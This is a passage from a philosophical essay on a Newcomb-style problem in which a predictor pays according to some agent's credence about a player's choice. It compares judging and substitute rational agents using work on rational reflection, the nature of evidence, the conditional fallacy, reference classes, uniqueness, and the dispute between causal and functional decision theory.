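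If the judging agent doesn't know Ann's exact chance of leaving the money, then by the Principal Principle its credence should equal its expected value for that chance. For example, if it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, its credence should be 0.2. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains that this holds only if the agent has no "inadmissible" information, meaning information that bears on the outcome other than through the chance. A reliable report of what Ann chose would be inadmissible, and would move the agent's credence to 0 or 1.

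Now let q be any agent's chance of leaving the money. A judging agent who knows q sets x = q, so the agent expects

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q).

This is the formula for Newcomb's problem with a proportional prize, in which a competent predictor's own estimate set the payment. That predictor was, in effect, already a judging agent. Rewarding the agent according to a perfectly rational agent's credence therefore turns a problem about beliefs back into a problem about acts. The resulting problem is fair because two agents who would act alike get the same prize.

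EDT and CDT then disagree again. Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that when the prize depends on the agent's probability of leaving the money, EDT recommends a probability of 1 and CDT a probability of 0. Learning that he always leaves the money would be good news for Ben, worth $799,200. But the predictor has already filled his box, so each time he leaves the $1,000, he causes himself to lose it.

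The theories disagree only if the agent doesn't already know what is in the box. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Neal argues that this is no longer Newcomb's problem but in effect the version with two transparent boxes. Ben is in the same position if the judging agent relies only on his record and he has read it.

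Neal's remedy is to imagine a contestant who is typical of her group but doesn't know what the group usually does. Similarly, suppose a player has never seen their own record and thinks they are equally likely to be someone who leaves the money 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If they leave it, they should become 80% confident that they are the 80% type, and expect x to be 0.68. If they take it, they should expect x to be 0.32. They should therefore expect $680,000 if they leave the money and $321,000 if they take it, so EDT recommends leaving it. CDT still recommends taking it.

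Neal thinks people could build a statistical predictor of this kind today, and the rational response would be to take both boxes. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor, however, would have to simulate a person's thoughts. The person then couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation, so even CDT would recommend one-boxing, because their choice might cause the box to be filled. Whether or not he is right, using a judging agent doesn't settle Newcomb's problem.

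The formula also causes trouble for programs that learn by trial and error. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call a setting policy-dependent if its rewards depend on an agent's policy, meaning its general way of choosing, as well as on its individual acts. They cite an earlier result that programs which learn a value for each act can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, roughly those whose acts look best given the policy itself. Here, taking the $1,000 looks $1,000 better under any policy, so such a program could settle only on always taking it, which earns $1,000 a round. Aryal and colleagues built a program that instead compares whole policies by their worst-case value, and it finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

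### When delusion still pays

A judging agent removes the direct reward for delusion, but a deluded belief can still be rewarded indirectly if it changes what someone does. Suppose again that Ann's chance of leaving the money is 0.1 + 0.8c, where c is her credence that she will. If her credence is 0.95, she leaves it 86% of the time. A judging agent who knows this sets x at 0.86, and her expected payoff is $860,140. If she corrected her credence to 0.5, the only rational one in this case, her expected payoff would fall to $500,500.

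This seems unobjectionable. The predictor rewards a pattern of behavior, and her delusion produces more of it, much as overconfidence may help a pianist play better and earn more. Any rule that rewards predicted acts will sometimes benefit people whose mistakes lead them to perform those acts.

Ben would now earn nothing extra by deluding himself into certainty, but he can earn more by signing the contract with his friend. A judging agent who knows about the contract will be almost certain that he will leave the $1,000, so he will get about $1,000,000.

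The drawback of using a judging agent is that Ann's own confidence no longer matters in itself, because the predictor pays according to how sure the judging agent is about her. Anyone who was interested in the original problem because its reward depended on the agent's own belief may feel that this replaces the problem instead of repairing it.

### A rational agent in Ann's place

A substitute agent doesn't need Ann's record, because it is estimating its own choice. If it knows which choice is rational, and knows that it will choose rationally, it can be certain what it will choose. The value of x then depends on which decision theory is correct.

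If CDT is correct, the substitute agent takes the $1,000, since doing so can't change what is in the sealed box. It foresees this, so its credence that it will leave the money is 0. Ann's box is therefore empty, and she expects 0.8 × $1,000 = $800.

If FDT is correct, the substitute agent reasons that the same procedure produces both its choice and its credence about that choice. If the procedure output "take", the agent's credence that it would leave the $1,000 would be 0, and the box would be empty. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 and is certain that it will. Ann's box then holds the full million, and she expects $1,000,800.

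EDT gives the same result as FDT if the substitute agent chooses before its self-credence is settled, because leaving the $1,000 is then evidence that it will get the million. If it already knows its self-credence when it chooses, EDT recommends taking the $1,000, as it did for Ben. The agent would foresee this, so its credence that it will leave the money would be 0. According to *Newcomb's Problem*, supporters of logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, make a related point, citing the version with transparent boxes to show that followers of EDT don't always end up rich.

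The table compares expected payoffs under the different rules. The last two rows are for agents who see themselves accurately.

| Agent | Own credence | Judging agent's credence | Substitute agent takes the $1,000 (x = 0) | Substitute agent leaves it (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $950,800 | $200,800 | $800 | $1,000,800 |
| Ben | $200,800 | $200,800 | $800 | $1,000,800 |
| Always leaves the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
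| Always takes the $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the reward follows a perfectly rational agent's credence, every player finds the same amount in the box. Neal remarks that if all the participants in Newcomb's problem were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and predicting them would be trivial. Here the predictor's task is trivial even if some of the players aren't perfectly rational. It could fill the boxes without meeting any of them, as long as it knew which decision theory was correct.

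Nothing Ann does affects x, so she seems to have no reason ever to leave the $1,000. She leaves it a fifth of the time, which costs her $200 on average. If FDT is correct, perfectly rational agents always leave the money and so, oddly, do worse than everyone else. A supporter of FDT could reply that if perfectly rational agents took the $1,000, nobody would have the million. Perfectly rational agents would then be paying for a benefit that others get for free.

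Ann's choice could still be evidence about the substitute agent's choice. Someone might be undecided about which act is rational, but think there is a 90% chance that they will do whatever a perfectly rational agent would do. Their expected payoff is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 given that they leave the money, and $101,000 given that they take it. Neal calculates the same sums for Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and EDT recommends leaving the money whenever the percentage is above 50.05%. But here the percentage measures how closely the player resembles a perfectly rational agent, not how accurate the predictor is.

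This reasoning doesn't help Ann much. A perfectly rational agent would presumably do the same thing each time, and she doesn't. If she usually chooses as it would, her record suggests that it takes the money. FDT also requires more than resemblance. Ann would need to be running the same procedure as the substitute agent, like a second calculator working on the same sum, and a perfectly rational procedure probably wouldn't leave the money one time in five.

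A substitute agent preserves the first-person side of the original problem, since the credence that counts is still an agent's credence about its own choice. But the prize no longer has any connection to the person who receives it.

### Deferring to the rational credence

Basing the reward on a perfectly rational agent's credence may seem natural because many philosophers think people should defer to that credence. In *Rational Reflection*, Christensen (2010) considers how someone's credences should fit with their opinions about which credences are rational. In his example, Brayden, a staunch Republican, is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat. He then learns that he almost always overestimates how likely unpleasant outcomes are and never underestimates it, so he should become less confident. Ava has the same credence and also doubts that it is exactly right, but she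 can reasonably keep it because she has no reason to think it is too high rather than too low.

Christensen's principle, which he calls Rational Reflection, fits both verdicts. It says that

Cr(A, given that Pr(A) = n) = n,

where Cr stands for the agent's credences and Pr for those that would be maximally rational for someone in the agent's epistemic situation. In one illustration, a bettor studies a mass of racing data and becomes 40% confident that a horse will finish in the money. A trustworthy "Epistemology Oracle" then announces that the rational credence, given those data, is 0.7. The bettor should move to about 0.7, even though the Oracle hasn't mentioned any new fact about the horses. If the same Oracle told Ann that her record supports a credence of 0.2, she should likewise give up her 0.95.

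If people are unsure which credence is rational, the principle requires them to average the candidates, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be the rational one, as Elga (2013) points out in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*. For example, someone who thinks the rational credence in rain is equally likely to be 70% or 90% would have to be 80% confident of rain. Elga argues that averaging is not always correct and proposes an amended principle that doesn't require it.

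Suppose averaging is correct and the predictor uses a judging agent with the same evidence as the player. If the player's credences obey Rational Reflection, their self-credence equals the average of the ideal credences they consider possible, which is also the value they expect x to have. They therefore expect the box to hold $1,000,000 times their self-credence, just as they would if the predictor paid for that credence directly. If Ann's credences obey the principle, she expects $950,000 under either rule, and only someone who takes her record seriously would expect $200,000.

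People can obey Rational Reflection and still be deluded, if they are equally wrong about what their evidence supports. Ann would violate it only if she admitted that the rational credence was 0.2 and kept her 0.95 anyway. She would then be like Elga's Joe, who describes the storm clouds and the low pressure and agrees that he ought to be extremely confident of rain, but says no when asked whether it will rain. Rational Reflection therefore can't replace the predictor's rule as a protection against delusion. The predictor has to use the credence that is actually rational, even if Ann thinks a different one is.

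Deferring to the rational credence is still much safer than deferring to one's own. Under Bas van Fraassen's older Reflection principle, people should treat their future selves as experts and match their present credence to the one they expect to have later. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses a counterexample from Christensen, in which a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, Reflection implies that you should already be 99% confident, although taking a drug is no evidence that you can fly. Likewise, once Ben knew he was going to swallow his pill, Reflection would require him to be 95% confident that he will leave the $1,000.

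Briggs repairs Reflection by limiting it to people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. Christensen's principle doesn't need this limit, because a drug can't distort a credence that is perfectly rational by definition, but it may need others. Christensen doesn't claim that the principle is correct, since it sometimes conflicts with other plausible requirements of rationality, and in a later paper, *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, he finds good reasons to doubt principles of this kind. The predictor can reward the ideal credence whether or not people are obliged to defer to it, but only if there is a single ideal credence. Christensen and Elga both assume this for simplicity, and other philosophers dispute it.

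Even if Rational Reflection is correct, it supports using a judging agent, not a substitute agent. The proposition A stays the same throughout Christensen's formula. If A is "Ann will leave the $1,000", then Pr(A) is the rational credence that Ann will leave it. A substitute agent considers a different proposition, "I will leave the $1,000". Elga sets aside such self-locating beliefs (beliefs about who, where or when one is) to avoid complications, but the distinction between the two agents depends on them. If Ann learned that a perfectly rational agent in her place would be certain of leaving the money, she would learn something about what she should do but little about what she will do. Unless the news changed her habits, her evidence would still support a credence of 0.2 that she will leave it.

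## What must the rational agent share with the actual one?

Ann's situation at the sealed box includes her memories, habits, preferences, powers of reasoning and evidence about herself. A perfectly rational agent can't share all of these, because it wouldn't be perfectly rational if it reasoned as she does. The predictor therefore has to give it better powers of reasoning and then decide how much of the rest to keep.

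A judging agent, who estimates what Ann will do, only needs to know her habits and preferences. A substitute agent, who takes her place and estimates its own choice, needs some preferences of its own to choose. If it wants money as much as she does, its choice depends on which decision theory is correct. If Ann would pay more than $1,000 for the pleasure of leaving money on tables, and the substitute agent inherited this taste, every theory would recommend leaving the money and x would be 1. The substitute agent could instead inherit her habit of leaving the money one time in five, which would make x 0.2, but such an agent doesn't seem perfectly rational.

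Both kinds of agent need evidence, and the choice of evidence can change Ann's prize by hundreds of thousands of dollars, even for a judging agent.

### Three stocks of evidence

So far the judging agent has had Ann's true record, which supports a credence of 0.2. Suppose instead that it has only her memories, and that her self-deception now leads her to misremember her record rather than just ignore it. She recalls leaving the money nine times in ten. A rational agent who takes these memories at face value will be 90% confident that she will leave it next time.

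Or suppose the judging agent knows the laws of nature and the complete physical state of Ann's brain and surroundings. It can then work out what she is about to do, so its credence that she will leave the money is close to 1 when she is going to leave it and close to 0 when she is going to take it.

| Judging agent's evidence | x | Ann's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Her true record | 0.2 | $200,800 |
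| Her altered memories | 0.9 | $900,800 |
| Her complete physical state | Close to 1 or 0 | About $200,800 on average |

More detailed evidence doesn't change the average payoff, just as it didn't matter on average whether the predictor could foresee Ben's exceptions. Her altered memories do change it, because they are false.

If the judging agent has Ann's complete physical state as evidence, the payment merely tracks her act. She finds about $1,000,000 when she leaves the $1,000 and almost nothing when she takes it, as in Newcomb's original all-or-nothing problem, and the predictor would not need the judging agent. The exception is when Ann's choice depends on a truly random event in her brain. Nobody could then predict her choice better than the chance of that event allows, and x might stay at 0.2.

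If the rational agent's evidence includes Ann's memories, the predictor again rewards delusion. Ben, who remembers his record correctly, gets $700,000 less than Ann. A pill that raised only his self-credence would still earn him nothing extra, but one that gave him memories like Ann's would earn him another $700,000.

One might reply that a perfectly rational agent wouldn't trust such flattering memories. Suppose it knows that of the people who remember leaving the money nine times in ten, half really did and the other half left it only twice in ten. It should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55% confident that Ann will leave it. This reduces her prize to $550,000, which is still far more than Ben's. It also reduces the prize of everyone whose memories are the same as Ann's but accurate.

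### Do Ann's false memories count as evidence?

Suppose Cleo is one of the people who are right. She has exactly the same memories as Ann, but she really has left the money nine times in ten. If the predictor pays according to the credence that their evidence supports, whether Ann and Cleo should get the same prize depends on what counts as evidence.

Epistemologists have argued about this using a more extreme case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes the case, which Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer introduced in 1983 by adapting Descartes's worry that a powerful demon might be deceiving him about everything around him. Imagine someone who has had the same experiences, apparent memories and habits of thought as you since birth, but whom such a demon is deceiving. You know that you have hands. Your counterpart doesn't know this about themselves, and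 may not even have hands, but many philosophers think they are just as justified in believing it as you are.

Cohen and Lehrer were attacking reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. The demon's victim forms beliefs in a wholly unreliable way, so reliabilism seems to imply that those beliefs are unjustified. Some reliabilists accept this and say that the victim merely has an excuse, like someone who breaks a rule because of a fact they couldn't have known. Others distinguish kinds of justification. Alvin Goldman, for example, granted the victim a "weak" kind that requires only blamelessness in forming the belief. Laurence BonJour objected that this misses the original intuition that the victim is as justified as we are, not just justified in some lesser sense.

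Internalists about evidence hold that two people whose minds are alike from the inside have the same evidence, whatever the world around them is like. On this view Ann and Cleo have the same evidence, so a perfectly rational agent with that evidence would have the same credence about each of them. A credence of 0.9 therefore isn't deluded in Ann's case, since her evidence supports it, and only the last 0.05 of her confidence is unsupported.

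Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of exactly what they know. Nobody can know something false, so Ann's evidence doesn't include the claim that she left the money nine times in ten, while Cleo's does. Nicholas Silins thinks this has an odd consequence. Since people's confidence should match their evidence, you should be more confident that you have hands than the demon's victim should be, although the two of you can't tell your situations apart. Similarly, Cleo should be more confident than Ann. The predictor might welcome this result, since it wants to avoid rewarding Ann's mistake.

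But Williamson's view doesn't bring x back to 0.2, because removing a false claim from Ann's evidence doesn't add the true record to it. She still knows that she seems to remember leaving the money nine times in ten, and a rational agent who knows only what she knows has to consider how often such memories are right. If they are right half the time, the agent will arrive at 0.55 again. Cleo's x would be 0.9, so she would no longer lose money because of other people's errors, but Ann would still profit from her own.

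Others take positions between these two. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* defends the view that evidence includes known facts about the outside world but isn't limited to knowledge, so even radically deceived people can often have justified beliefs. *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* argues that no evidence is false, and suggests that internalists should identify evidence with states of mind, which are neither true nor false. Ann's evidence would then be her state of seeming to remember, which she shares with Cleo.

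Comesaña, in *A Plea for Falsehoods*, argues that false beliefs can be rational because people can act rationally on them. In his example, a friend tells you he will be at the movies if it rains and at the park if it doesn't. The forecast gives a 90% chance of rain, so you go to the movies. It rains, but your friend has unpredictably gone to the park. Your belief about his plans was false, but going to the movies was still rational. Comesaña thinks it couldn't have been rational if your belief had been irrational.

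This is convincing when others have misled the agent. If a clerk had given Ann a forged copy of her record, it would be harsh to call her irrational for believing it. But Ann in effect forged the record herself. Robert Audi makes the related point that a brainwashed person's belief seems to have less in its favor than the belief of the demon's victim, even if both people are blameless. An internalist can answer that Ann's earlier self-deception was irrational but her present credence is not, much as Ben's decision to take his pill was rational but the credence it gave him was not.

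Internalists also have to decide which states of mind count. Ann may have memories of taking the money but never recall them. If her evidence includes those memories, it supports a credence below 0.9. If only the memories she is now thinking about count, she can raise x by keeping her mind on the pleasant ones. *Three Forms of Internalism and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2012) argues that nearly all internalists face a demon problem of their own. If a demon erased all the memories that someone wasn't thinking about, it can seem that the beliefs they were thinking about would be no less justified than before.

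Whether internalists or externalists are right about evidence, Ann has a motive to alter her present state of mind if her reward depends on what that state supports. Reliable external records are harder to alter. An internalist could let the predictor use Ann's true record while denying that it is part of her evidence.

### When making the agent ideal changes the facts

A substitute agent has trouble even with true evidence. Suppose the predictor gives it Ann's record, which shows that she takes the money four times in five. That record is false of an agent that always chooses rationally. If the substitute accepts the record as its own, it is mistaken about itself. Its credence that it will leave the money is then 0.2, and Ann's box holds $200,000. If it rejects the record, it no longer has Ann's evidence. Its credence is then 0 or 1, depending on which decision theory is correct, and her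 box holds either nothing or $1,000,000.

Evidence about Ann's poor judgment causes the same problem. Suppose she has learned that her estimates of herself usually run 0.15 too high, so she ought to lower them. A perfectly rational agent has no such bias. If it had her evidence, worked out a credence of 0.20 from her record and then lowered it to 0.05 to correct for her bias, the adjustment would introduce an error.

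*The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (Shope 1978) calls this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Philosophers often try to explain a fact about someone's actual situation by what would be true if some condition held. They commit the fallacy when they overlook that the condition, if it held, would change the thing they are trying to explain. Shope found examples in the work of several epistemologists, including Roderick Chisholm and Gilbert Harman, and in John Rawls's definition of "good".

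A standard example concerns reasons for action. Some philosophers hold that you have a reason to do something if you would want to do it were you fully rational and informed. But *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert, 2016) explains that people often have reasons to seek information or become more rational. Their fully rational and informed selves wouldn't want to do either, because they would gain nothing from it. The theory therefore overlooks reasons that people have only because they aren't fully rational and informed.

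### Examples and advice

In *Internal Reasons*, the philosopher Michael Smith (1995) proposes a way around this by distinguishing two models for using an ideal agent to work out what someone has reason to do. On the "example" model, people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want to do in their place. On the "advice" model, they have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, given what they are actually like.

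Smith illustrates the difference with a case he adapts from Gary Watson. A squash player suffers a humiliating defeat and is so angry that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, so on the example model she should do the same. But if the actual player gets that close, she won't be able to stop herself from hitting him. A fully rational adviser would know this and want her to leave the court and calm down.

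The substitute agent is like Smith's example because it shows what a perfectly rational agent would do at the sealed box. The judging agent is more like his adviser because it treats Ann's habits and weaknesses as facts about the case. It estimates what she will do instead of recommending anything, but it avoids the conditional fallacy in the same way as the adviser. Ann's record describes what Ann does, so it stays true when a rational agent learns it. The judging agent can also know that Ann's estimates tend to be too high and correct them without changing its own.

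An adviser still has to know which parts of a person's psychology to treat as fixed. Tubert holds constant what the person is able to do and the desires that don't rest on other desires. These include a wish for a gin and tonic, but not a wish to drink from a particular glass if the person has it only because they mistake the petrol in the glass for gin. By analogy, a judging agent should treat Ann's habit of taking the money as fixed but not adopt a credence that rests on false memories. The rule works well here because the predictor can check those memories against her record, but it is less helpful if the memories are the only evidence anyone has.

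Smith's critics have attacked the advice model on other grounds. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's objections to it. Smith wanted to preserve a link between people's reasons and what would motivate them if they were rational. Johnson thinks a model about advice loses this link, and a model that keeps it amounts to the example model. *Good advice and rational action* (2000) adds that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise, and in practice take advice only from others.

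These objections are less of a problem for the predictor. A judging agent doesn't have to motivate Ann, so it doesn't need the link that Johnson thinks Smith has lost. Ann also doesn't have to find out what the judging agent thinks before she chooses. The predictor does need to know this, but it can study her as an outsider would, without asking what some better version of her would say.

It is safer if the judging agent never speaks to the actual agent, because the conversation itself can change her situation. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticizes Kate Manne's theory that people have a reason to do something only if an ideal conversation with a wise adviser would leave them at least somewhat motivated to do it. Hyun imagines a Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has good reason to call an old friend, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks.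 After talking to the adviser, she would not want to call anyone.

The same could happen to Ann if her confidence affects her behavior. In the earlier case where confidence helps somewhat, the judging agent would put her chance of leaving the money at 0.86. If it told her this and she believed it, she would become less confident, which would lower her chance and make the estimate wrong. The advice model removes the conditional fallacy only if the ideal agent does not affect the situation it is judging.

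### A substitute agent that knows too much

Giving a substitute agent complete physical information creates a further problem, because the agent would then know its choice in advance. Baker argues in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that for this reason no agent could be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

Baker distinguishes two ways to know what you will do. You can know it because you have decided to do it, which doesn't stop you from deliberating, or you can know it from something else, such as a brain scan or the laws of psychology. He thinks that someone who is certain of their act on this second kind of basis can't rationally deliberate about it. An omniscient agent would have such certainty about all its future acts, so it could never rationally deliberate. But a perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something, so no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly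 rational.

Baker gives a separate argument because he worries that the common intuition that deliberation would be pointless for such an agent comes from confusing what will happen with what must happen. Suppose a substitute agent is certain, from the state of its brain, that it will take the $1,000. It can't give up this certainty at will, because beliefs based on conclusive evidence aren't under voluntary control. Nor can it rationally decide to do what it is certain it won't do. So it can't decide to leave the money, and leaving it is no longer in its power.

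Hieronymi thinks people can be certain of a decision they have yet to make, so she would presumably resist the conclusion. In her adoption example, the person never has to decide against the prediction, because their own reasons eventually lead them to the act they foresaw. If Baker's argument works, a fully informed agent can't choose anything other than what it foresees, but it may still be able to make that choice for the reasons it sees.

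Baker considers letting the agent set aside what it knows about its own acts while it deliberates. He compares this to a teacher who ignores students' musical tastes when grading papers. This is sensible because the papers' merits don't depend on how the teacher grades them. But if the right choice is by definition the one a fully informed agent would make, nothing independent of that agent's choice can show which information would mislead it.

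One could instead settle for an almost perfect agent. Baker sees three main ways to weaken it: it could lack knowledge of its own future acts, lack reflective control over its motives, or deliberate despite what it knows and so be slightly incoherent. These three agents may choose differently, and he doubts that there is a scale for deciding which is the most rational overall. Ignorance of its future acts would require a further fault, though it may seem the mildest of the three. An agent that knows its brain state and the laws of nature could infer its act, so it must either be ignorant of these as well or fail to draw an obvious conclusion.

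This is a problem for the predictor only if it gives a substitute agent complete physical evidence. A substitute agent with ordinary evidence can be ignorant of its own brain, as people are. A judging agent can know everything about Ann's brain because it isn't deliberating about what Ann should do.

Baker denies that Smith's advice model escapes his argument. Smith's adviser is an idealized version of the person it advises, and it has to know what that person would do in every possible circumstance. One of these circumstances is becoming ideal, so the adviser would know what it would do itself. Baker uses an example to show why the adviser needs this knowledge. Suppose the only way to defeat an army of torturing demons were to drink a potion that makes you ideal. An adviser who didn't know whether you would then fight the demons or join them couldn't tell you whether to drink it.

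This reply works against Smith because his adviser and advisee are versions of the same person. But a judging agent can be someone other than Ann, and could then predict what an ideal Ann would do without predicting anything about its own choices, even if Ann were about to drink the potion.

### Ann's reference classes

Suppose the predictor chooses a judging agent and gives it Ann's true record. So far in the example, nothing has distinguished in advance the occasions when she leaves the money, so the agent could use her overall frequency of 20%. Real records are rarely so uniform. Suppose hers covers 100 occasions, and today she is playing in the morning with nobody watching.

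| Past occasions | Number | Times she left the money | x | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | $200,000 |
| In the morning | 40 | 14 | 0.35 | $350,000 |
| With nobody watching | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | $100,000 |
| In the morning with nobody watching | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | $250,000 |

Today's game belongs to all four groups, so each frequency has some claim to be the right one. It also belongs to the group of all games anyone has played. If people in general leave the money half the time, using that group would give an x of 0.5. This is the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century. The instruction to consider "agents in the same situation" doesn't solve it, because each row of the table defines "the same situation" differently.

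Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. The last row is the narrowest class, but four occasions are hardly enough to be reliable. Ann left the money on only one of those mornings, and if she had taken it then too, x would be 0. A sensible judge would give some weight to that row and some to the larger groups, but the record doesn't determine how much.

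The judge also can't solve the problem by narrowing the class as far as possible. The narrowest class contains only today's game, and the frequency in it will be 0 or 1 once Ann has chosen. *The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that a class with a single member lacks the generality that makes reference classes useful. It contains no past cases to learn from. The judge could predict today's choice from Ann's complete physical state, but only by using laws that also apply to other cases.

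Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty also affects the main interpretations of probability other than frequentism, at least in the versions that offer real guidance about what to expect. People often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probabilities as frequencies. He thinks one part of the problem disappears if we take conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that Ann leaves the money given that it is morning then doesn't conflict with the probability that she leaves it given that nobody is watching. But he accepts that another part remains, because anyone who acts on a probability must still decide which conditions to use. The predictor has this problem, since it can put only one sum in the box.

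Over a long series of games, the choice of class may matter less. If the judge always separates mornings from the rest of the day, it sets x at 0.35 in 40 games and at 0.10 in the other 60, which averages 0.20. Any other division of Ann's own record, such as by whether there were onlookers, gives the same average as long as the judge applies it consistently and her habits don't change. Using other people's records can change the average, and here would raise her typical prize to $500,000.

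*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making predictions about many people at once also helps, because statistical methods can then greatly reduce the problem, though they can't solve it for a single individual. For instance, if two judges disagree about thousands of players, the predictor can compare their estimates with what those players do and correct whichever judge is further off. If they disagree only about Ann's game this morning, her choice will be weak evidence of which judge is closer, because judges who said 0.10 and 0.35 would both have expected her to take the money.

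## Is there one credence that every perfectly rational agent would have?

Even after the predictor has chosen a judging agent and settled exactly what that agent knows about Ann, two perfectly rational judges with the same evidence might reach different credences. There would then be no single ideal credence for the predictor to reward. In some cases there may be no ideal credence at all.

### Different starting points

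The judge's credence of 0.2 depends on Ann's record and also on the judge's prior, which this report has left out so far. The prior is the set of credences the judge had before it saw the record, and the laws of probability put few limits on it.

A neutral judge starts out treating every long-run frequency as equally likely. It should then reason, by Laplace's rule, as if it had seen two extra games and Ann had left the money in one of them. Ann left the money in 20 of 100 actual games, so its credence is 21/102, or about 0.206. A hopeful judge expects most people to leave the money, and its prior is equivalent to ten extra games in which she left it eight times. Its credence is 28/110, or about 0.255.

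| Ann's record of leaving the money | Neutral judge | Hopeful judge | Difference in prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 0.286 | 0.600 | About $314,000 |
| 20 in 100 | 0.206 | 0.255 | About $49,000 |
| 2,000 in 10,000 | 0.2001 | 0.2006 | About $540 |

With enough evidence, these two judges nearly agree. But some priors prevent agreement however much evidence there is. A judge could be certain from the start that Ann has a 0.95 chance of leaving the money in each game, independently of the other games. It would attribute her record to a very unlikely run of luck and stay at 0.95. This judge breaks no law of probability, so if perfect rationality required only coherence, Ann's own credence could be ideal. Calling her deluded assumes that evidence can support one coherent credence better than another.

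Roger White defended a much stronger claim, known as uniqueness, in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). According to uniqueness, a person's total evidence makes exactly one attitude toward any proposition rational. Permissivists deny this. White argued that if the evidence really allowed someone either to believe a claim or to disbelieve it, they might as well take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* reconstructs his arguments and concludes that they fail. A permissivist can reply, for instance, that the choice isn't arbitrary for someone who already has a prior, because the prior and the evidence together determine what they should think.

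Another argument for uniqueness concerns the edges of the permitted range. Suppose the range runs from 0.206 to 0.255, but the judges aren't sure where it ends. A judge whose credence is 0.255 should suspect that this is outside the range, and could avoid the risk by moving inward. If that makes 0.255 irrational, the range is smaller than we supposed, and the same reasoning applies to each new edge until only one credence is left. The argument works only if a judge should move whenever another credence seems more likely to be permitted, which a permissivist needn't accept.

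*Uniqueness, Evidence, and Rationality* points out that anyone who accepts uniqueness must also hold that something can affect what people should believe only by affecting their evidence. This would help the predictor, which could then ignore Ann's outlook on life and look only at what she knows. But it is a strong claim, and the paper argues that White's case for uniqueness doesn't establish it.

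### Averages, ranges and Ann's own prior

If several credences are permissible, the predictor could average them. The neutral and hopeful judges' final credences average about 0.230, which puts $230,000 in Ann's box. If the predictor instead averages their priors and then updates on the record, the result is only 0.206, which puts about $24,000 less in the box. The result is lower because the hopeful judge expected a record quite unlike Ann's, so updating on the record greatly reduces the weight of its prior. The predictor also has to decide which judges to include, since adding the immovable one raises the average of the final credences to 0.47.

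The ideal credence could instead be a range. A range may describe the evidence most faithfully, but the predictor must still put a definite sum in the box, so it needs a further rule for choosing a point in the range, such as the bottom or the middle.

A third option is to start from the agent's own prior and correct only the mistakes made after that. This suits a more modest version of uniqueness. According to *An Argument For Uniqueness About Evidential Support* (2016), Thomas Kelly replied that White's arguments show at most that a single person can't rationally take two different views of the same evidence, which leaves open that different people could rationally disagree about it.

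But Ann's delusion may be in her prior. Suppose she began with as much confidence in herself as if she had already left the money in 190 games out of 200. A judge that starts from that prior and takes full account of her real record arrives at 210/300, or 0.70. Her box holds $700,000, while Ben, who started with a neutral prior, gets about $206,000. The predictor could rule out Ann's prior as unreasonable, but it would then need a standard for reasonable priors, which it hoped to avoid.

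### Which decision theory does a perfectly rational agent follow?

With a substitute agent, the predictor has to know whether CDT or FDT is correct before it can fill the box. So nobody can use this version of the game to find out which theory is correct.

It is hard to see how the predictor could know this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmail victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1. Under FDT, the victim should refuse, as in the earlier blackmail case. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed, but he admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. Comparing expected payoffs doesn't help either, because, as a commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* notes, each theory calculates expected utility in its own way and so comes out best by its own calculation.

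The same commenter suggests that CDT and FDT address different questions. CDT is about which act is most rational in a particular situation, and FDT is about which decision algorithm is most rational across all situations. If so, "a perfectly rational agent" could mean an agent that always performs the most rational act, which gives x = 0, or one that runs the most rational algorithm, which gives x = 1. The two camps might then disagree only about what the phrase means.

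Neither camp thinks that a perfectly rational agent would be only half sure of leaving the money, so setting x at 0.5 as a compromise would match neither view.

There are also more than three candidates. Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of CDT and EDT, which evaluate acts on the supposition that the agent has its actual credences, values and options, even if the agent is unsure what they are. If a substitute agent doesn't know its own self-credence, ordinary EDT can treat leaving the $1,000 as evidence of a high self-credence, and so of a full box, and recommend leaving it. Self-confident EDT holds the actual self-credence fixed, which also fixes what is in the box, so it recommends taking the money.

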